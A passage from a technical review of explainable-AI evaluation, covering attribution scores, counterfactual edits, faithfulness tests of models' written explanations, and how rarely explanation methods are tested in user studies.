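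A variant of RISE that selects passages for a shorter context can select two copies of the same passage, although according to the paper it should also credit at most one. The variant scores each candidate conditional only on the most recent text, so both copies get the same score, and it doesn't rescore the candidates after each choice.

The experiments don't show a clear advantage for RISE. In 30 tests on GPT-2, RISE and removal effects had identical results on both measures, including the spread. In another test with 20 prompts, RISE divided credit among duplicates less than a deletion-based method did (0.50 against 0.73, where lower is better), but attention-based scores did better than both, at 0.29. RISE also had the least stable rankings of the three. Sengupta and colleagues regard this instability as intended, because RISE moves credit away from repeated text.

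### Scoring all the copies together

Treating a passage and its copies as a single part of the input avoids the choice among the three policies. RISE has a version for groups, which measures what a group adds to everything outside it. In the example with two answers, A and its copy together provide 1 bit, and so does B. Both scores are 0.5, as they were before, and further copies of A would not change them. This is the stability that Sengupta and colleagues wanted for individual passages, but the group score does not determine how much each copy contributed.

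Finding the copies is the difficult part, which Yuan and colleagues automated with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model first writes down the fact that the marked region provides and the numbers or phrases that express it. A search then collects other blocks of text that might contain the fact, and the model checks each one. Finally, they mask the marked region and every block that passed the check, a step they call set-level masking.

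They compared automatic masking with masking all the known copies, in the three models other than GPT-6.1 Sol. Masking only the marked evidence left 76 to 86% of the correct answers intact. Automatic masking left 32 to 38% intact, and masking the known copies, again in whole blocks, left 20 to 24%. Covering the same amount of unrelated text instead changed the share left intact by less than 5 percentage points, so the loss of context alone doesn't explain the drop.

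A simpler rule masks every block that contains one of the numbers or phrases, without checking the block. This left only 8 to 21% of the answers intact, but it masked three times as much of the page, because a figure such as 41% can mean unrelated things in the same document. Only 27% of the extra blocks it masked were copies, compared with 61% for the checked version. It also changed whether the answer was right in 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% for the checked version.

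The checked version still found only about 55% of the pages with copies, short of Yuan and colleagues' target of 70%. If it misses a copy, the answer can stay the same after masking, so a fact that the answer depends on will still look unimportant.

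## Realistic counterfactual edits compared with attribution scores

Masking every copy of a fact shows whether an answer depends on it, but leaves grey boxes on the page. A realistic edit changes the fact instead and leaves an ordinary document. When attribution scores correctly identify what a prediction depends on, it is often reasonable to expect edits to high-scoring parts to change the prediction more easily than edits to low-scoring parts, but this doesn't always happen.

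### Necessary and sufficient inputs

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a small model with three yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if

$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \ge 0.5$$

and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the model approves loans, and that the features are a steady job, savings and a guarantor. An applicant with all three reaches 0.6 and gets the loan.

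A set of features is sufficient if keeping its values guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the other features. The job and the savings are sufficient, because together they reach 0.5. A flipping set is a set of features that can change the prediction while the other features stay the same. The job is a flipping set by itself, because the applicant has only 0.2 without it. The table lists the minimal sets of each kind, which no longer qualify if any feature is dropped.

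| Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal flipping sets |
|---|---|
| Job and savings | Job |
| Job and guarantor | Savings and guarantor |

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that every flipping set shares a feature with every sufficient set. Otherwise, we could flip the prediction without changing any feature in the sufficient set, which contradicts the definition of sufficiency.

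They also proved the converse, that if a set shares a feature with every sufficient set, some change to the features in it must flip the prediction. This is because the features outside it can't include a whole sufficient set, so they don't guarantee the prediction. Either column of the table therefore determines the other. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces this duality to older work on diagnosing faults in systems.

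The theorem applies when an edit may flip the prediction to any other class, but not when it must flip it to a particular one. Its argument still works if we count only realistic inputs, provided that both definitions use the same set of realistic inputs.

A feature is necessary if changing it alone can flip the prediction. By the duality, a necessary feature belongs to every sufficient set, as the job does here. If missing features are set to zero, the Shapley values are the same as in the beetle example, with 0.67 for the job and 0.17 for each of the other two features.

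A counterfactual explanation could still leave out the job. "You would not have got the loan without your savings and your guarantor" is true, although it names the two features with the lowest scores. The scores are also correct, because the job contributes more on average and the counterfactual describes only one way to lose the loan.

An edit can also change which features are necessary. Once the guarantor is removed, removing the savings is enough to lose the loan, so the savings' score should rise, as the remaining mutation's score did.

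Ignatiev and colleagues compared flipping sets with SHAP scores on a model made of decision trees, which distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they collected the pixels in the 100 smallest flipping sets they found, about 60 of the 784 pixels on average. About 40% of these pixels were also among the same number of top SHAP pixels, compared with about 8% expected by chance, so the two kinds of explanation are clearly related.

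Attribution scores can also be a starting point for finding the sets. Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, scored the phrases in a text with a version of LRP. They call a set of positive phrases sufficient if the model still predicts the same class when they suppress all the other positive phrases. They keep the negative phrases, because without them a few positive phrases could too easily be enough. Their version of LRP divides each contribution by the sum of the absolute contributions, so it doesn't conserve the total and the redistribution identity doesn't apply to it.

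### Early tests on questions and loan applications

Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, tested attribution scores on a RoBERTa model that answered questions about short texts. In one example, the model correctly answered "yes" when asked whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave the word "documentary" a high score in both films' descriptions, which suggests that the model compared the two. But the model still answered "yes" when the researchers replaced "documentary" with "romance" in either description or in both.

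The scores may still have been right, because integrated gradients usually compares the input with a baseline of mask or padding symbols. If the model outputs "yes" whenever a genre appears in both places, replacing "documentary" with a blank changes the answer, but replacing it with "romance" does not. The heatmap shows the comparison with a blank, but a reader needs the comparison with "romance" to tell whether the model compared the genres.

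For 50 such questions, Ye and colleagues made four versions of each by swapping the property in question, such as a nationality or a film company. They tried to predict from the original heatmap alone whether the answer would change in any version. Their rule predicted a change if the total score of the property words was above a threshold. They ran a similar test on 50 questions that require two facts, where the edit added a misleading sentence, and on 276 SQuAD questions with sentences written to mislead. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

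| Basis for the prediction | Yes-or-no questions | Two-fact questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 52.0 | 56.0 | 52.1 |
| Model's confidence | 64.0 | 66.0 | 58.3 |
| LIME | 72.0 | 74.0 | 67.7 |
| SHAP | 72.0 | 76.0 | 65.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Scores for pairs of words | 84.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 |

The last row shows their own method, which applies integrated gradients to the attention between words, one layer at a time. Its lead on yes-or-no questions makes sense, because comparing two properties is an interaction, and a separate score for each word can't show which words the model compared. But the 12-point lead is only six questions. They also chose each threshold to give the best accuracy on the same questions, so all the attribution results are somewhat optimistic.

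They also found that reordering the paragraphs often changed the answer. Scores for words are unlikely to reveal this, because the words stay the same.

Mothilal and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on three standard datasets about income and credit. For 200 cases in each, they used a program to search for counterfactuals that changed only one of the three highest-scoring features. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, the program found fewer than half of the counterfactuals requested, and often fewer than 30%. When it could change any feature except the top three, it found almost all of them. On the income data and the German credit data, it also succeeded nearly every time when the top feature was held fixed, which means the top feature was almost never sufficient for the prediction.

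This result is weaker evidence against the scores than it may seem, because it compares one feature with 17. By the duality, a single feature is sufficient only if it belongs to every flipping set, which is a demanding condition in a model with 20 features. Mothilal and colleagues also asked for up to eight different counterfactuals per case. In the third dataset, LIME's top feature was usually a loan grade with seven levels, so changing only the grade could give at most six. Features with higher scores were still generally more necessary, with one exception in LIME's ranking. A high rank was some evidence that changing a feature would matter, but it didn't mean that the feature decided the outcome.

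### Fluent edits as a test of attribution

The models in those tests were small by current standards, and people wrote many of the edits by hand. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, automated the edits for autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. These models don't normally learn to fill gaps, so masking or deleting words easily makes an input out-of-distribution.

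They first train a second language model as an editor. It sees a text with 5 to 50% of the tokens masked, followed by the text's label, and learns to write out the complete text. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's example, the editor has to restore "a clear sense of purpose" from a version without "sense" and "purpose", given the label "positive". The test then works as follows:

1. Score each token by how much it favors the predicted label over the runner-up.
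2. Mask the top 10% of the tokens, and have the editor fill the gaps to fit the runner-up label.
3. Run the original model on the new text. If the prediction hasn't changed, mask another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

The result is the average share of tokens masked before the prediction flips, counting texts that never flip as 50%. A lower number is better because it means the method found words that change the prediction when fewer tokens are replaced. The table shows results for two versions of Gemma-2B on film reviews, with GPT-J as the editor. One version was trained further on the task, and the other was a general version trained to follow instructions.

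| Method | Trained on task, short reviews | Trained on task, long reviews | General version, short reviews | General version, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 32.2 | 32.4 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| Removal effect | 33.4 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.8 | 36.5 | 43.2 | 42.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| SHAP | 44.9 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.9 |
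| Random order | 44.3 | 43.2 | 44.3 | 45.8 |

Gradient size and removal effects do best on the model trained for the task, while integrated gradients and SHAP do about as well as a random order. On the general version, all the methods are within about four points of random, and gradient times input becomes the best method for long reviews. No method consistently beats random for this version on a third dataset, of news topics.

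It makes sense that gradient size did well, because the test measures how easily changing a word flips the prediction, not whether a method divides the credit correctly. Integrated gradients was also at a disadvantage because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh approximated its integral with only five steps.

To check whether the edited texts were natural, they counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For the general version of Gemma, at least 93% of the texts with mask symbols were out-of-distribution, compared with 20 to 81% of those with deleted words and only 1 to 11% of those from the editors. For the version trained on the task, almost none of the texts were out-of-distribution, even those full of mask symbols, probably because this version's probabilities had become a poor measure of how natural a text is.

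The choice of replacement also changed how the attribution methods ranked. On the general version, the rankings from any two of the three editors correlated at about 0.75 on average, but an editor's ranking correlated at only 0.48 to 0.57 with one from deletion, masking or blocked attention. On the version trained on the task, all the correlations were at least 0.74.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the agreement between editors as support for their test, but this support is weaker than it looks because all three editors had the same kind of training and could share the same biases. Fluent edits solve the problem of strange inputs, but a flipped prediction doesn't prove that the original words mattered, because an editor can also flip a prediction by adding evidence. If it replaces "film" with "disaster", the review becomes negative even if the model didn't use "film". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh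 acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may flip the label by using the same shortcuts as the model.

### Inserted words and written explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in sentences, which have no scores to add up. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests these explanations by inserting words into the input. If an insertion changes the answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted words.

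In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted "neutral", with the generated explanation that not all men are tall. Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changed the prediction to "contradiction", which is correct because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which is false and doesn't mention the color.

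One study tried up to 32 insertions per input on versions of T5, a small language model, trained to give both answers and explanations. Half of the insertions came from a trained editor and half were random adjectives and adverbs. For 31 to 59% of the inputs, depending on the model and the task, at least one insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. The search was designed to find failures and would find more with more attempts, so these figures aren't error rates for ordinary explanations.

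The insertion test concerns necessity, since the answer would have been different without the inserted word. A second test by Atanasova and colleagues concerns sufficiency. It turns the reasons in an explanation into a new input and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For example, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people talking "does not mean they are having a chat". Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the first implies the second. On the task of picking which of two sentences violates common sense, 23 to 40% of the explanations failed this test.

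### How much a mention proves

An explanation can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, as Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. It then mentions every inserted word but tells the reader nothing about which ones mattered. They propose measuring the correlation between how much an insertion changes the model's probabilities and whether the explanation mentions it. The size of the change is

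$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

where P and Q are the model's probabilities for each answer y before and after the insertion. This also captures a rise from 1% to 49%, which the original test ignores because the top answer stays the same.

The table shows how much the choice of test matters for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, when it answered first and explained afterward.

| Task | Insertions that changed the answer but went unmentioned | Correlation between impact and mention |
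|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 29.3% | 0.41 |
| Multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge | 24.1% | 0.08 |
| Which sentence violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.17 |

The multiple-choice explanations look the most faithful in the first column and least faithful in the second. They tended to be long and to repeat much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words mattered.

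The correlation also has a problem, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) describes. Most random insertions don't change the answer, so explanations lower the correlation mainly by mentioning words that had no effect. Suppose that a model's long explanations mention 80% of the insertions that change the answer and 40% of those that don't, while its short ones mention 40% and 10%. If half of all insertions change the answer, the correlation is 0.41 for the long explanations and 0.35 for the short ones. If only 1.4% do, as Siegel and colleagues found for one model and task, the short explanations score higher, at 0.12 against 0.10, although the mention rates haven't changed.

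They instead ask the model for explanations of different lengths and plot the two percentages against each other. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to impact and 1 if they match it perfectly. In the example, the area is 0.74 regardless of how rare the important insertions are.

On this measure, larger models gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones from the same family. Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that all their measures rose with task accuracy. But even a large model could give an unfaithful explanation for a single input. Inserting "greyish" before "building" raised the probability that Qwen2.5-72B gave to a man being outdoors from 0.2% to 93.8%, and the explanation didn't mention the word. Siegel and colleagues caution that the tasks involved only common sense, which gives a model little incentive to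 hide how it reached its answer.

None of these measures checks how an explanation uses the word. Siegel and colleagues concede that an illogical explanation would pass if it mentioned the right words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, come closer to checking meaning by comparing how much changing each concept in a question affects the answer with how often the explanations imply that the concept influenced it. They use explanations of both the original question and the edited versions, whereas most tests of attribution scores use explanations of only the original input.

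An explanation that omits the inserted word can also be less flawed than the insertion test suggests. Atanasova and colleagues note that an insertion might change the answer by shifting the model's attention to other parts of the input. In the network that needs both "great" and "fun", for example, inserting "fun" changes the output, but the two words share the credit equally. An explanation that mentions only "great" fails the test, even though it names one of the two words responsible.

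They reply that the explanation should still mention the insertion, because it changed the answer. This is convincing if the question is why the answer changed. But the model is given only the edited text and asked to explain only its new answer, so it has no information about which word was inserted. A single omission is therefore weak evidence against an explanation. A low correlation between the importance of words and whether explanations mention them, measured over thousands of insertions, is much stronger evidence, because faithful explanations should at least mention important words more often than unimportant ones.

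Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) object more broadly in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that many such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another, since the process that produced the answer is usually unknown. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as evidence about the model's internal steps. The objection matters less to readers who only want to know which inputs the answer depends on, because changing the inputs tests that directly.

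### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to edit an input so that their answer would change to a given target. They then gave each model its edited input in a new conversation and checked whether it gave the target answer.

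In one school arithmetic problem, someone puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans and then doubles the weight. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, the model changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26 in a new conversation. Changing the amount to 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

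For most of the models, fewer than 10% of the edited arithmetic problems produced the target. These failures partly reflect weak arithmetic, especially because the models had to answer without writing out any steps, and they are weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. Edits succeeded far more often on sentiment in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), where those of the two larger models flipped the predicted class at least 94% of the time. But a model could turn a positive review into a negative one just by knowing what a negative review looks like, without any insight into which words had led to its own prediction.

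The earlier conversation can also affect whether an edit seems to work. In a task of predicting income from descriptions of people based on census data, 53% of the edits by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model produced the target prediction in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the original answer and the request for an edit were still in the context. A user who checks a counterfactual in the same chat could therefore see it succeed when it would fail in a new one.

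*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits the explanation instead of the input. A model answers a question using only the explanation, rewrites the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, then answers again using the new version. This tests whether the answer follows from the explanation, but not whether the explanation describes how the model reached its original answer, because a justification invented afterward could pass the test just as easily.

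## How rarely counterfactual explanations are tested on people

Researchers can check whether a counterfactual changes the prediction by running the model again. To find out whether the explanation helps the person who reads it, they need a user study, in which people see explanations and researchers measure their understanding, performance, trust or satisfaction. Such studies are rare, even though Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations with people such as refused loan applicants in mind.

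### The 2021 survey

In *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) counted how often researchers had tested counterfactual explanations on people. They started with 52 methods for generating counterfactuals from two 2020 reviews and added 48 that those reviews had missed. They don't describe how they searched for the extra papers. The survey covers 117 papers in all, some of which test counterfactual explanations in general without proposing a method.

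Of the 117 papers, 36 contained a user study. Only 25 of the 100 method papers tested their own method on people, and only 7 compared it with another method in a user study. The abstract gives the share of the 100 methods with user tests as 21% rather than 25%, probably because 21% is 25 out of all 117 papers.

| What the paper contains | Papers | Share of 100 | Share of 117 | Share of 127 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
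| Any user study | 36 | | 31% | 28% |
| A user study of its own method | 25 | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| A user study comparing its method with another | 7 | 7% | 6% | 6% |

The last column is there because *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites the survey as "31% (36 out of 127 papers)". Keane co-wrote both papers. However, 36 out of 127 is 28%, so 127 is probably a misprint for 117, which would give 31%.

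Other papers attach the percentages to the wrong claims. *Features of Explainability* (2022) says that 21% of 117 papers included any user testing, but the correct share was 31%. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2024) gives the share with any user testing as 21% of 100 studies. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) says that only 7% of the papers proposing counterfactual methods performed any type of user evaluation. It cites Delaney and colleagues, whose abstract does say that people had tested only about 7% of the methods. In the original survey, however, 7% is the share with a comparative user study, and more than three times as many papers had tested their method on people in some way.

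The survey describes even the 7% figure in two ways. Keane and colleagues first use it for methods compared with a rival, then for methods whose user studies address their detailed properties. These differ because a study could test whether people prefer explanations with fewer changes without including a rival method. The preprint's annotated bibliography marks each paper as a method, a user study or both, but it doesn't settle the counts either. For example, the text lists a 2019 paper by Goyal and colleagues among the user-tested methods, while the bibliography marks it only as a method.

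The main conclusions hold whichever denominator is used. By early 2021, at least three quarters of the surveyed methods had no user study of their own, and more than nine in ten had never been compared with another method in a user study. The claim that 93% had no user testing at all is wrong.

The current share is unclear. Keane and colleagues reported that it was falling as the number of methods grew, but there seems to be no newer count of counterfactual papers. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (July 2025) still relied on the 2021 figures. Papers that cite 21% or 7% in the present tense are therefore describing a literature that is more than five years old.

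### Wider counts

Newer counts cover explainable AI as a whole, which includes attribution methods and many other techniques. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. They kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", then read these and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their method on people, which is 54% of those 237 but only 0.7% of the original 18,254.

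The 0.7% is best read as a minimum, because nobody checked the 18,001 papers that the second search left out. That search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test" or "interview", but not "study". The phrase "a user study with 200 participants" would therefore not be enough for an abstract to match. The search would also miss a paper that describes its experiment only in the main text.

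Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their search may be imprecise, but note that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. This is a fair defense of the claim that user studies are rare, but not of the exact figure. They also write that fewer than 8 in 1,000 of the papers that don't explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people. They can't conclude this from their data, because all 128 papers with a human test came from the group that did mention humans. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work, repeats a version of this claim in its article about the study and gives the number of validated papers as 126.

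Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analyzed 607 explainable AI papers that contained user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. If all 607 were among the 18,254 papers, at least 3.3% of those papers would contain user studies. This is only a rough check because the two collections may not overlap that much, but it also suggests that 0.7% is too low.

The 607 papers can't be used to estimate what percentage of papers test explanations on people, because Pičulin and colleagues selected papers that had user studies. So did Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) for the 97 papers they reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*. These collections are more useful for judging the quality of the studies. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most are hard to reproduce, don't discuss their limitations, and lack a baseline or placebo explanations. A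 placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model. Without a placebo for comparison, a rise in trust may only mean that people like to receive a reason, whatever it is. In most of the studies, the participants and settings also had little resemblance to real users and the situations in which they would need an explanation.

Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen didn't report the number of participants, and several relied on only two or three experts. Some simply asked people whether the system was explainable, or compared the new explanation with one that was obviously worse. A count of user studies therefore overstates how much reliable evidence there is.

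A fourth count falls between the extremes. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model reported user studies in 11% of the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, so the 11% is approximate.

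| Count | Papers in the denominator | What counts as a test | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keane and colleagues | 100 counterfactual methods, up to early 2021 | User study of the proposed method | 25% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three conferences | User study, according to a language model | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in a database | Matching phrase in the title or abstract, then confirmed by reading | 0.7% |
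| Suh and colleagues | 237 papers with such a phrase | Experiment with people, confirmed by reading | 54% |

These figures are consistent with one another, and they aren't evidence of a decline from 25% to 0.7%. They also depend on where the papers were published, because user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, which Moshkovitz and colleagues left out. Suh and colleagues' large denominator includes papers that make no claim about helping people. Measuring how often papers fail to support such a claim would require identifying the papers that make it and reading them in full, which none of these counts did on a large scale.

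### Why there are so few

The most common reason given for the lack of user studies is that they take time and money. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine learning researchers avoid them because they are slower and more expensive than computed tests, though they call this evidence anecdotal. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) also describes its authors' own user studies as time-consuming. Domnich and colleagues add that experts are hard to recruit and that results may not be reproducible, because people disagree about what makes an explanation reasonable.

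Cost is a convincing reason to skip user studies when the intended users are doctors or pilots, but it is less convincing when the explanations are meant for the general public. Domnich and colleagues recruited 206 people online for a questionnaire that took 42 minutes on average, and Röber and colleagues had 236 participants for an experiment of about half an hour or less. Many research groups should be able to run studies of this size.

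Making the situation realistic is harder, because participants in an online study lose nothing if a bank refuses them an imaginary loan. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) argues that a proper test requires people who feel unfairly treated by an automated decision about their own lives. Recourse here means the changes a person could make to get a different decision.

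Such people may be hard to find, because few companies seem to offer counterfactual explanations. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024), there are no known public datasets of real recourse, and even the standard bank loan example doesn't seem to exist outside the research literature. The closest equivalent is the list of reason codes US lenders use when they refuse credit. One code means that the applicant has too many bank cards with a high balance compared with the credit limit. It doesn't specify how many cards are too many or how far the balance would have to fall, which a counterfactual explanation would.

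Other researchers don't think a user study is necessary. In the 109 papers without one, Suh and colleagues found that some researchers called their method explainable by design, while others thought it was enough to train the model on data from people or compare its output with human labels. Many took it as obvious that people would understand short explanations in plain language. Suh and colleagues reply that even a short text in one's native language can be confusing.

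They also answer the objection that people are biased and that representative samples are hard to assemble, pointing out that standard machine learning datasets have the same problems and researchers use them anyway. This deals with the worry about bias, but every later method can reuse an existing dataset with almost no extra work, while each new explanation method needs new participants.

Domnich and colleagues try to remove this difference by training language models to predict people's ratings. Their best model chose the correct rating from three levels 85% of the time. This could make it easier to compare many methods, but the models predict only how people rate an explanation, including how well they feel they understand it, and not whether those people could then predict what the system will do.

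Some practitioners may not know how to run a good test. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Only four had conducted a user study. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) argues that researchers adopted user studies quickly but without clear guidelines, and often reuse questionable designs. More studies of the same kind may therefore not help.

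### When computed metrics are enough

Many questions about explanations don't require participants. A computer can check whether a counterfactual flips the prediction, how many features it changes, and whether the remaining attribution scores add up correctly after a deletion. Asking people can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, because they may prefer one that misdescribes the model. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for instance, didn't need a user study to show that the horse classifier relied on the source tag.

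*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* similarly assigns computed tests to the technical components that generate an explanation and user studies to its presentation. Even the strongest critics make exceptions. Suh and colleagues exempt work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, since experts can check the discovery directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research on a model's internal workings that mainly aims at scientific understanding. In their count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. A faithfulness test is the right kind for a paper that claims only faithfulness, provided that the test avoids the problems of deletion tests.

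Researchers often claim that people will find their counterfactual explanations plausible, but support this by measuring how close the edited input is to the original. As Keane and colleagues point out, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with 2 rooms but makes no sense as an explanation. Papers also use different measures of distance, and Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which one matches people's sense of closeness. Nor did papers agree on how many features an explanation may change, with proposals ranging from one or two to between 8 and 30.

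Keane and colleagues want to keep such metrics, because nobody can run user studies to compare every pair of 100 methods. They propose a standard set, including distance, the number of changed features and the share of cases for which a method finds a good counterfactual. But they want user studies to establish first which values people find acceptable. This step matters because *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found only weak correlations between common metrics and people's ratings.

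### Scores before and after an edit

User tests of redistributed attribution scores seem to be even rarer. A brief search found no study that shows people the scores before and after an edit and tests what they learn from the change, though one may exist.

The closest match was *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), in which participants edited reviews with highlighted words. The researchers recorded which words people changed and how much the model's confidence fell. These measurements show that people responded to the highlighting, but not whether they could interpret a change in it. In *CafGa* (2025), one group created attributions for a language model's answers, and participants then chose the most helpful of three attributions for each case. This compared methods on the same input, not attributions for two versions of the input.

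This gap matters because a correct change can look like a mistake, as in the QuickBooks example. A user might also accept a wrong change because the words with high scores seem sensible.

To test whether recomputed attribution scores help people, researchers could delete one phrase from a review and ask participants which further deletion would change the model's verdict. One group would see the recomputed scores, a second would see only the original scores, and a third would see the model's outputs without any scores. The review would need several redundant phrases, because with only one word left, a conserving method's score usually equals the output. If the first group did no better than the second, recomputing the scores would have little value for these users, however consistent the changes were.

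## What experiments with people have found

Few experiments with people have used explanations of a neural network. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran one for *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, in which they showed practitioners the phrases that most influenced a network's summaries of news articles. Three of the eight studies in the table used a neural network, so applying the results of the other five to networks that process text or images is an inference.

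| Study | People | Task | System explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Features of Explainability* | 127 | Predict whether someone is over the alcohol limit | A formula |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 | Estimate house prices | Random forest (many decision trees) |
| *Explain, Edit, and Understand* | 173 | Edit hotel reviews to lower a model's confidence | BERT (neural) and a linear model |
| Delaney and colleagues | 42 and 5 | Correct misclassified digits and doodles | Convolutional network (neural) |
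| *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* | 167 | Rate counterfactual explanations | XGBoost (many decision trees) |
| *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* | 20 and 41 | Choose between two ways to get a loan | One decision tree |
| Domnich and colleagues | 206 | Rate written scenarios | No single system |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | 88 | Compare highlighted articles | Summarization network (neural) |

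### Predicting what a system will do

In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne tested counterfactual explanations with a simulated app that uses a standard formula to determine whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The formula takes five inputs: units drunk, time spent drinking, body weight, gender, and whether the stomach is full. Participants guessed the app's result for 40 imaginary people, and after each guess they saw the right answer and a message. One group read, for example, that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units, and a control group read only that he was over the limit. All the participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

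Over both halves, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Guessing would give 50%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups, about two more correct answers in every 40, was statistically significant. The paper reports this effect as 0.22 standard deviations, but its means and standard deviations imply almost 0.6, a medium-sized effect.

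In the second half, people got better at judging cases by gender or a full stomach, but not by weight, units or drinking time. They improved whichever message they had read, so the explanations probably didn't cause the improvement. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values matters, since gender had two and drinking time had 60.

Participants' satisfaction did not match their accuracy. On a satisfaction questionnaire, the counterfactual group averaged 27.8 points, the control group 25.9 and the causal group 22.8, and trust followed the same order. The causal group was significantly less satisfied and less trusting than the counterfactual group, although its accuracy was not significantly lower. The accuracy results don't support the conclusion that a causal explanation is worse than none, though the satisfaction scores alone might suggest it.

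An explanation can make people feel that they understand a system better without helping them predict it, which is more dangerous than the reverse. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues with a simulated app that advised diabetics on insulin. People who received contrastive rules, which say why the app recommended one dose and not another, felt that they understood the app better than the control group. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

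Röber and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation with SHAP scores and with no explanation. A point counterfactual describes one alternative house for which the model would predict a value about €50,000 lower, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for each feature. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, although Röber and colleagues call the design "within-subjects" in the abstract.

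In the first 20 rounds, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and the explanation, and then estimated the true price. Compared with no explanation, errors were about 0.16 standard deviations smaller with intervals, 0.12 with point counterfactuals and 0.10 with SHAP scores. Only the result for intervals was statistically significant, though the p-value for point counterfactuals was 0.079.

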